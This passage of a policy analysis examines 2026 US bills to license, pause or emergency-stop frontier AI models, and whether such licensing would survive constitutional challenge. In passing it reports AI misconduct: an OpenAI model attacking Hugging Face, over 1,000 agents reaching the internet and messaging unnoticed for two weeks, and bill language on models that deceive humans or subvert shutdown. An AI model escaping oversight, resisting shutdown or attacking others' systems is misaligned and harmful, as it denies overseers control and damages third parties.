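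Loss of control is a simpler trigger than catastrophic risk, because officials can point to something the model has done. The Hugging Face attack might have met it without any estimate of deaths or damage. A model that helped a terrorist by following instructions would not be out of control, so the department could act only if the law also covered that kind of emergency. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Those rules would also have to deal with open weights. Requiring a kill switch to work on every copy would prevent developers of covered models from publishing their weights, while requiring it only on the developer's own servers would leave other copies unaffected.

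If Congress passed both July bills, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act provides that no other law authorizes a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. Adding such a reference to the Kill Switch Act would resolve the conflict. Without it, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order in the cases where the danger was greatest, although the department might still be able to act on smaller losses of control.

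### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a full discussion draft on December 2. Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three new bills, which also included Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, internally or to the public. ARI had proposed something similar in August. An evaluator on site can see a model change from week to week, whereas a FRONTIER verifier could go six months between reports. The government would also do its own testing, so companies could not seek out a lenient verifier. However, this would require many more public employees with rare skills, and CAISI has already struggled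 to fill such jobs.

Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Romney group's 2024 bill also contained a power to prohibit, but the power would be more useful here because evaluators would normally have seen the model before the Secretary had to decide. In practice, this might come close to licensing if developers could not deploy a model until the evaluators had finished.

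The draft would also let CAISI limit the pace of development, which no other bill of 2026 had tackled directly. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of its models, or on the inputs used to develop them. Inputs presumably include computing power, so CAISI might cap how much more of it a company could use for its next model. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. These powers go further than earlier licensing proposals that focused on release, since a company might break a limit with a model it never meant to sell. Limits on capabilities would be harder to enforce than limits on inputs, because a developer may not know how capable a model will be until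 after training it.

The Secretary's emergency power to halt models would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. In 2026, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos two months after announcing it, so developers could release several generations of models during those 18 months. In that period the Secretary could stop a model but would have no agreed safety standard to judge it by. An agency needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, but the draft could have put evaluators in the companies before the standards were ready.

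*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That sounds narrower than the "present or impending" risk in section 8. Jacobs also called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so a company whose model attacked a stranger's computers might have to pay for the damage even if the government had never ordered the model stopped.

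### Two Senate efforts in September

In September 2026, one group of senators was negotiating a plan to combine a duty of care for developers with a government power to block models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and courts usually enforce it after harm has happened. The power to block models would let officials act before any harm occurs.

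Opponents blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. It would have required that officials get access to a model 45 days before its release, compared with 30 days in Trump's executive order, but the release would not have depended on their approval.

### Emergency orders instead of licenses

The main attraction of emergency orders is that developers can release most models without approval. A licensing agency has to process applications even for harmless models, while a department with emergency powers can concentrate its few experts on the models it considers risky.

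Emergency orders also leave less room for the favoritism that Conner feared. An official who dislikes a company can leave its license application unanswered for months, and the company may never learn why. Under section 8, that official would have to sign an order, explain its basis, show the developer the evidence and defend any suspension longer than 45 days in court. The first 45 days could still do serious damage to a company in the middle of a product launch.

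Section 8 lets the government stop a model with a provisional order and make the full finding of danger later. This partly answers the usual objection that the government has to prove danger while the model keeps running. The harder task is learning about the danger early enough to issue the order. The July bill does not require developers to notify anyone before a release. They may publish the report on a new model on the day they launch it, and companies outside the top tier have no licensed verifier who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers send the government summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months, but a company could finish a model and release it between two summaries.

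Acting a week late may be tolerable for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one with open weights. A developer could publish the weights and the report together, and thousands of people might have copies of the model before officials had read the report.

Officials may also hesitate to suspend a model that businesses already depend on. The Secretary would have to act on a preliminary determination, perhaps while the company insisted that rival models were just as dangerous, and then justify the suspension again every 90 days.

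Proving that a model is dangerous is hard when the evidence is ambiguous. If tests suggest that a model might help a novice make a pathogen, but experts disagree, a licensing agency can withhold approval until the evidence is clearer. The Secretary, by contrast, has to decide whether the risk is already "foreseeable and material", and if it isn't, the developer may go ahead. How much this difference matters depends on how often dangerous models look harmless or doubtful at launch, and nobody has good figures for that.

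A short notice period would remove much of the difficulty without requiring a license. If the FRONTIER Act required developers to give the government access 45 days before release, as the AI Safety Board bill would have done, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before anyone had downloaded the weights. Developers would have to wait to release every new model, including harmless ones, but they could count on a release date even if the department never tested the model.

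## Bills of late 2026 that would require federal permission

Two bills introduced in late 2026 would make developers wait for an official's approval, however long that took. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on September 23. The bill would permanently ban some AI systems and put other advanced systems under a new federal department. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

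### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

Sanders announced the bill on September 3, almost three weeks before he introduced it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability, but a criminal law needs a more exact definition, and the sponsors changed theirs between announcing the bill and introducing it.

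*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary issued with the announcement, defined superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also included a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the U.S. government. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

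Dropping "match" from the definition narrowed the ban. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as people, so by his account the first definition could have banned a product that had just gone on sale. Under the later definition, OpenAI could argue that matching people is not enough to trigger the ban.

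The ban's scope would still depend on which people models are measured against. A model may beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to the best specialist in each field. If the average adult is the standard, the ban could cover models that companies already sell.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. Almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a strict ban on the capacity to deceive would remove most of them from the market. A list of warning signs would only help officials decide which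 models to examine.

The sponsors' summary suggests something in between. Under it, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. That would make little sense if a system with such a capability could not be made acceptable.

### The pause

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the earlier Senate bills. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the new department could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced. The regulator could therefore lower it without going back to Congress, as MIRI had wanted in 2024.

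If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as MIRI estimates, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A developer in September 2026 could then achieve with 10^25 operations roughly what had taken 10^26 in the summer of 2024. With the lower threshold, the pause would therefore apply to companies well behind the frontier as well as to the leaders.

| System | During the pause | After the pause |
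|---|---|---|
| Trained with fewer than 10^25 operations | Development continues | No charter needed unless the threshold falls |
| Trained with 10^25 operations or more | Development stops | The company needs a charter, and the model needs approval before public deployment |
| Superintelligence, whatever its size | Banned | Banned |

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Developers could keep improving a hospital's small model for reading scans, but a drug company that relied on a general-purpose frontier model would have to keep using the existing version until the pause ended.

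The pause would start at once and last until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few departments are ever fully staffed, so much would depend on who decided that this condition had been met. The President would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate to confirm the nominee, and Congress to provide the money. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by delaying any of these steps. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who favored lenient rules.

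Other proposals suggest how long a good-faith effort might take. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft gave its agency 30 months to write deployment rules for the most dangerous systems, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. Those proposals assigned the work to existing institutions or a single agency, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would first require the creation of a cabinet department.

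### Charters, approvals and inspections

Stan writes that once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit a plan before developing each model and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The bill would thus require permission for both the company and each model, whereas Altman had left unclear in 2023 which of them should hold the license.

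It is less clear whether a chartered company would have to wait for the department to respond to its plan before training. If it only had to submit the plan, the department might not object until the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Officials would then face some pressure to allow the model.

The final approval requirement applies to public deployment, but the incidents the sponsors cited happened inside companies. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet in July and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

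The department would have other ways to learn of such a problem. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, and companies would have to give its secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers (Wilkins). An inspector with that access might have spotted the agents' messages sooner than OpenAI did, but only if the inspector had looked in the right place. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have no comparable access to companies.

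Such broad access creates a danger because foreign spies, who now have to break into several laboratories, could target a single department instead. Inspectors would reduce that danger if they worked only on a company's premises and took no copies of the weights, though this would be less convenient.

### Penalties, and how a company could lose its permission

People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could also be barred from the industry for 10 years, Wilkins reports. That would resemble revoking a professional license, although AI engineers have never needed one. It could also be a more effective threat than prison, since a prosecutor might find it hard to ask a jury to imprison a programmer who had followed her manager's instructions.

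For companies, the sponsors propose the "corporate death penalty", which generally means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. The Graham-Warren bill of 2023 allowed a similar penalty, but only at the end of a long procedure. Sanders and Casar would allow the penalty against any entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, so a single secret training run during the pause could be enough to incur it.

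The government would hesitate to use a penalty this severe against a large company, as it would with the Graham-Warren penalty. Prosecutors could threaten prison terms and industry bans as lesser penalties, but these also require proving an offense.

A regulator also needs a way to withdraw permission from a company that has committed no offense. For example, researchers might discover that a model the department had approved in good faith could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The sponsors' summary does not mention withdrawing a charter or an approval, and neither Roll Call nor Wilkins describes such a power. But the summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so officials could presumably make the company retrain the model. They would have to establish what the model could do, which is easier than showing that a catastrophe was imminent. If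 the model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction, probably despite the earlier approval.

Neither of these powers fits a charter holder that had become careless, for example, one that stopped guarding its weights properly while selling a model with no forbidden ability. To suspend the charter, officials would want an express clause naming the decision-maker and the required finding. Otherwise, the company could cite *Seatrain*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let an agency rewrite a certificate it had already granted. Even with such a clause, the notice rules of the Administrative Procedure Act would apply, because the Act counts a charter as a license.

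### The arguments over a ban

Sanders compared AI development to a car racing toward a cliff, and said that easing off the gas is not enough and "you hit the brakes". Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". In more detail, the sponsors argued that three companies had not acted on their own promises, and that the bill would make them do so. Meta had said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

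The companies' promises support a narrower law than the sponsors wrote. Each company had promised to stop if its own safeguards fell short, but the bill would stop every developer above the threshold, including one with excellent safeguards. A law that enforced the promises would let an official suspend a company's work after finding its safeguards inadequate. Sanders could answer that nobody outside the companies can yet make that finding, so the country needs a pause until someone can.

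Some people who build these systems supported the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who objected to "playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their statements are evidence that some people inside AI companies fear superintelligence, but they don't address whether the department should run a system of charters, or how.

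Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a power to shut down a dangerous model, but he did not endorse the ban. He credited the ban's sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Other members of Congress who worry about AI may well also support a shutdown power but not a general pause.

Casar also acknowledged hearing from people in the tech industry and elsewhere who opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, and the sponsors also wanted to use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. But the domestic pause would begin immediately, while a treaty with China could take years.

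How much that matters depends partly on the size of the American lead. President Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he was right about the lead, a pause of a few months would do little harm. But the bill's pause has no fixed length, and the harm would grow with every month the department remained unfinished.

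### The MONITOR Act

Schiff first argued for something less than a license. His September 13 post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" to evaluate risks and report them. He wanted a law that applied to every company, including those that had not volunteered, and wanted companies to pace new developments safely. "Unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it", he wrote. Such monitors could warn the government about a model without having any power to delay it.

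The bill Schiff introduced 81 days later goes further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a "full-on licensing regime" in which an advanced model needs approval before release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish an evaluation system, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. Schiff's office presented the act as part of a larger AI safety package in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

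The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, but under its July version a developer that received a bad report could probably keep selling its model. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval, so the verifier's findings would affect whether the developer could sell its model. The closest earlier proposal is the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft, which also combined private auditors with a federal permit.

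Much depends on how the regulator and the private verifiers divide the work. If officials had to approve every model that a verifier passed, the verifier would in effect grant the license, and developers would look for a lenient verifier. Officials who could reach their own conclusions would need enough experts to challenge the verifier's findings, and the Commerce Department has had trouble recruiting such people. If a verifier were discredited, all the approvals that relied on its tests would become doubtful together, and the regulator would have to either suspend several models at once or leave them on sale during retesting.

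Hashim and colleagues do not say which models count as advanced or what a model must show to win approval. They single out the FRONTIER Act as lacking binding federal safety standards, which implies that the MONITOR Act has some. The definition of "advanced" would decide whether the license requirement covered five companies or 50. A vague approval standard would leave applicants unsure how to qualify, a complaint Mowshowitz had made about the Center for AI Policy's scoring system.

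They also write that all three frontier AI bills before Congress in December would let the government block dangerous models. In a licensing bill, this could mean only that the regulator can refuse an application, or it could include a separate power to stop a model the regulator has already approved. Their account does not mention suspension or revocation, or what finding either would require. If the regulator can only refuse applications, the model in the pathogen example would keep its approval after researchers discovered the danger, and officials would again have to rely on export controls or persuasion.

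Even so, Hashim and colleagues rank the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills to date. They prefer the SAFE AI Act, mainly because it would let officials limit the pace of development. A license for release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to design the next one. Schiff wrote about pacing in September, so he may be open to adding such limits.

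He had also warned that regulation should not "lock in monopolies" or cede ground to China. Those were the main objections to Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, and a bill that requires approval for each release is open to them too. The effect on smaller companies would depend largely on whether the law gave the regulator a deadline.

### Models already on the market

The Sanders-Casar pause applies to development, so a company could presumably keep selling models it had already released. It is less clear how far the company could repair them. Anthropic dealt with the flaw in Fable 5 by training a separate classifier, which would probably take far fewer than 10^25 operations. If fixing a flaw required training the model itself further, that training might count as developing an advanced system, and the pause could then prevent the company from fixing a known flaw.

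After the pause, companies would need a charter to sell any advanced AI, including existing models. If the department refused a company's application, the company would have to take its older models off the market too. This would give officials much more power over existing products than the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have, because that draft's grandfather clause apparently left those products without a permit that officials could suspend.

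The charter requirement might also affect models with open weights. An American cloud company that charged customers to use a downloaded model could count as selling advanced AI, and would then need a charter even though it had not trained any models. That rule would not cover people who ran copies on their own computers and sold nothing. If the ban on precursor characteristics applied to those copies, the department would have to find them to enforce it.

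The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so models already available when the law took effect would stay available unless Congress also required approval for continued sale. Companies would have a reason to release models before that date and to keep old ones on sale for longer afterward. The regulator could discourage this by treating a substantial update as a new release, but a company could still keep selling an unsafe model by leaving it unchanged.

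### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Cappelletti wrote in September that the Sanders-Casar bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over in January 2027. They will then chair the committees, so they can hold hearings on licensing bills and bring them to a vote. The current bills will expire when this Congress ends, a month after Schiff introduced his, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

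Some Democrats want to start with the strictest measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day one". Wilkins reported in November that the Sanders-Casar bill was gaining support and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York was also pushing for it, but he was unsure whether moderates would join. He also quoted Ted Lieu, who accused Republicans of letting the "AI industry run wild". Lieu's own Kill Switch Act, however, would let developers release models without approval.

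Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a licensing bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has described superintelligence as the prize in a race with China, so he seems very unlikely to sign a law that bans it.

The MONITOR Act would be less of a break with the president's policies, because federal officials already review some models before release. He might still prefer the current arrangement, in which his staff decide case by case without publishing their criteria. Signing the bill would also make federal permission a legal requirement, and his administration says it does not require permission now.

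State law complicates any bargain. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate group working on a duty of care wanted its bill to override state AI laws. The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts would all leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Democrats could offer to override those laws in return for Republican votes on licensing, but they would lose some of their own members' votes, and Republicans such as Chip Roy oppose the idea too.

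The rival bills give cautious members of Congress several ways to vote for AI safety without voting for a license. The SAFE AI Act and the Kill Switch Act both have Republican sponsors. Nathaniel Moran, who sponsored the Kill Switch Act, argued in December that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. An emergency power fits that message better than a rule that every advanced model must wait for approval. It would also be easier than a cabinet department to attach to a bill the President wants to sign, such as the annual defense authorization.

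Public opinion could move Republicans further. A poll that the newsletter Transformer published in early December found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown in AI. In the same series, Lori Trahan argued that Democrats should not wait for the 2028 election to act. If they pass a bill in 2027, it would most likely contain what the three December bills share: a regulator in the Commerce Department, compulsory evaluations and a power to block a dangerous model. Negotiators would then have to decide whether a developer may release its model if the regulator has not answered. The MONITOR Act would not allow this, and its supporters would probably find that provision the hardest to keep.

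## Whether a license and its revocation would survive in court

The MONITOR Act would make a developer wait until the regulator answers. That requirement may be hard to get through the Senate, and it is the part of a licensing law that a judge would be most likely to question. A developer could argue that the license restrains speech, that Congress gave the agency too much power, or that the agency revoked the license without a fair hearing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) examines these arguments and concludes that a carefully written licensing law could survive them. Alex Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the paper. MIRI calls it a "starting point for future work" because the subject lies outside its governance team's expertise.

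### Freedman and the film censors

The usual test for licensing expression comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have licensed the film. The Court reversed the conviction because the law set no deadline for the board, left it to the exhibitor to sue, and did not guarantee him a prompt ruling. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six to win on appeal. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

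The Court still allowed states to require exhibitors to submit films in advance. But the censor must either issue the license or go to court within a brief period fixed by law, and in court it must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be as short as possible, and the court must rule promptly. The justices also let Freedman challenge the law although he had never applied for a license, so an AI developer with a good speech claim could probably sue without applying first.

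Later cases relaxed these rules somewhat. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a plurality of the justices thought the government did not have to go to court if the applicant was likely to sue. A theater owner has little at stake in one film, but a frontier developer could lose billions of dollars and can afford good lawyers, so a court might well let an AI agency wait for the developer to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system does not need the *Freedman* safeguards if it regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content.

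### Encryption code and the export rules

Two cases about encryption software are more closely related to AI. Both concerned the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

The better-known opinion, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), is no longer law. Daniel Bernstein, an academic, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the regulations required him to get a license before posting its source code online. Two of three appeals judges found this an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. Officials could refuse a license whenever export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges considered almost no limit. The 90-day deadline for a decision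 no longer applied if officials referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer, even if academics sometimes used it to communicate. On September 30, 1999, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. *Bernstein* has therefore not been binding even within the Ninth Circuit since then, though Mark describes it only as not binding outside the circuit.

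The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export the printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said the electronic version would need a license if it included controlled software. Under the court's opinion, what the code can do still affects how strong the government's reasons for regulating it are. The government must also show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural". Commerce had amended its rules by the time of the decision, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing requirement was valid.

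The government would have had difficulty meeting the demand to show real harms in September 2025, when Mark wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. It has better evidence now, at least about hacking, because one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The government would still have to rely mostly on tests for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

If a court followed the reasoning of the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would look harder to defend than the old encryption rules, because it applied "until further notice" and had no 90-day deadline. Limiting it to foreigners would not have helped, because the panel was concerned with Bernstein's right to speak, regardless of who was listening. But Anthropic's case differs from Bernstein's because the company was selling the use of a machine rather than trying to publish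 text that people could read.

### Weights, outputs and research

A court might find that the First Amendment protects some parts of an AI system and not others. Mark thinks it probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, since engineers write them in languages such as Python and discuss them with each other. He thinks it probably does not protect the weights, because they are instructions to a machine, sometimes trillions of numbers, and nobody reads them as an argument. He compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and writes that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel actually expressed no opinion on object code, because the case did not involve any. Mark may still be right about weights, but *Bernstein* does not settle the question. A developer could also reply that researchers study published weights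 and build on them.

Outputs look much more like speech. Sunstein argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that although AI is not human, restrictions on it can raise serious First Amendment issues when they affect human speakers or listeners. Mark similarly thinks courts would treat a chatbot's text as an amplified form of its user's speech, not the model's. Salib (2024) argues that outputs are not protected speech, and notes that scholars who disagree with him can't settle on whose speech they are. Some attribute the speech to the programmers, and others think nothing in existing law rules out rights for the AI itself.

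The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that if AI outputs had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Few judges would want that result, so courts will probably protect at least some outputs. They could still leave others unprotected, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech never decided it, because the case settled. In that lawsuit, over the death of a 14-year-old user, the chatbot company Character Technologies claimed that its users had a right to receive what its chatbot produced. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company assert that right on their behalf, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026)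 attacked her reasoning as contrary to "law and logic", and Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argued that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. Even a ruling would have been an imperfect guide to licensing, because the case concerned liability for harm that had already happened.

Courts have been more willing to strike down laws aimed at political content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district court struck down California's restrictions on election deepfakes, according to the free-speech group FIRE (2026). That ruling would help a developer if officials refused a license because of a model's politics, but it is much less relevant if they refused one because the model can break into a power grid.

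If outputs are speech, suspending a license raises the same prior-restraint problem as refusing one. The Supreme Court has defined prior restraints to include administrative orders that forbid communications before they occur. An order to switch off a chatbot would stop all its future conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A fine for breaking a safety rule would be easier to defend because it would punish something the company had already done.

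Restrictions on research would be harder still to justify. Mark considers a scheme for classifying AI research as secret, which he calls a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it did not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A licensing law could mostly avoid this problem by leaving developers free to publish their papers.

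### Testing what a model says

Even if the First Amendment applies, the government can regulate speech if it has a good enough reason. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules based on content, which means the rules must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Content-neutral rules face a less demanding test and need only be substantially related to an important government interest.

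A licensing law could fall on both sides of that line, because a threshold of 10^26 operations does not depend on a model's output, while a test of whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen does. Mark argues that such tests target dangerous conduct, and contrasts them with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. He concedes that the distinction is difficult, since nearly everything a language model does is text, and training it to pass a safety test can change its answers on other subjects. An article in Lawfare is less favorable to regulation, arguing that rules aimed at language models call for strict scrutiny.

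Mark thinks a narrow rule about weapons could pass even that test. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to prove that either organization was about to attack the United States. Mark considers biological weapons a closer parallel to that case than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

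*Holder* helps the government on how serious a danger must be, but the case did not involve a license. An agency with an excellent reason to keep a model off the market could still lose in court because its procedure was too slow. Mark accepts this, and calls limits on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, an "administrative prior restraint". If the First Amendment applies and the limits depend on content, he wants clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

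### Cato's objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". If *Freedman* applied, Duffield would be right about most of the draft's procedures. The draft sets no firm deadline for officials and puts a heavy burden of proof on a company that challenges a stricter rule, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor.

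"Unprecedented" is an overstatement, since the Commerce Department had required licenses to export encryption code. "Abjectly" assumes an answer to the question Judge Conway left open. Courts might also treat the draft's four permits differently. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court gave a building permit requirement as an example of a general law that poses little danger of censorship, even though a city could misuse it against a newspaper's printing plant. A permit for a collection of computers resembles a building permit, while a permit to offer a chatbot to the public is much closer to a film license.

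Duffield's colleague David Inserra made a broader case in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (July 2024), which treated generative AI as a tool for creating art and making arguments. After the June 2026 export controls, the Cato Institute objected that one official's decision could "silence entire models". It wanted any new law to keep safety standards content-neutral and to avoid suppressing content beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk partly provides such a list. Cato's request is compatible with licensing if officials may refuse or suspend a license only because of those harms.

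### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Frontier models change faster than Congress can legislate, so most sponsors want an agency to set at least some of the details. The Constitution requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That test is lenient, but two newer doctrines are stricter.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use general wording in the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift from coal to other sources. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, ending their practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

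Both rulings are a greater threat to a president who stretches an old statute than to an agency acting under a new one. Mark is certain that AI licensing is a major question and thinks no existing agency has the necessary authority. His example is the Defense Production Act, which exists to increase the supply of things the military needs. Model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. But a law that prohibited releasing certain models without a license would answer the major questions objection directly. According to Mark, Congress would not have to list every measure the agency could take, as long as the statute made clear that such measures fell within the agency's authority.

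*Loper Bright* makes the wording of a licensing statute more important. If Congress required a license for "sophisticated" models, as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would, judges would ultimately decide which models are sophisticated. If Congress let an official adjust a numerical threshold, as the Sanders-Casar bill would, judges would mainly ask whether the official had stayed within that power and given good reasons for the number, since courts can overturn a rule that is "arbitrary" or ignores an important part of the problem.

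The ruling also makes it riskier to leave out a revocation clause. An agency might argue that a general power to enforce the law includes a power to revoke licenses. Before 2024, a court might have deferred to that argument if the statute was unclear. A court would now interpret the statute itself, with *Seatrain* as a precedent, and might also treat shutting down a model used by millions of people as a major question.

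Even with clear authority, an agency could take a long time to change its rules. According to Mark, the White House budget office can spend 90 days reviewing a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can spend another 90 days reviewing the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI estimated, a threshold could be twice as high as it should be by the time it took effect.

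New reporting forms could take even longer because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark gives a total of 208 days, but the steps he lists add up to 268 when the budget office's final review is included.

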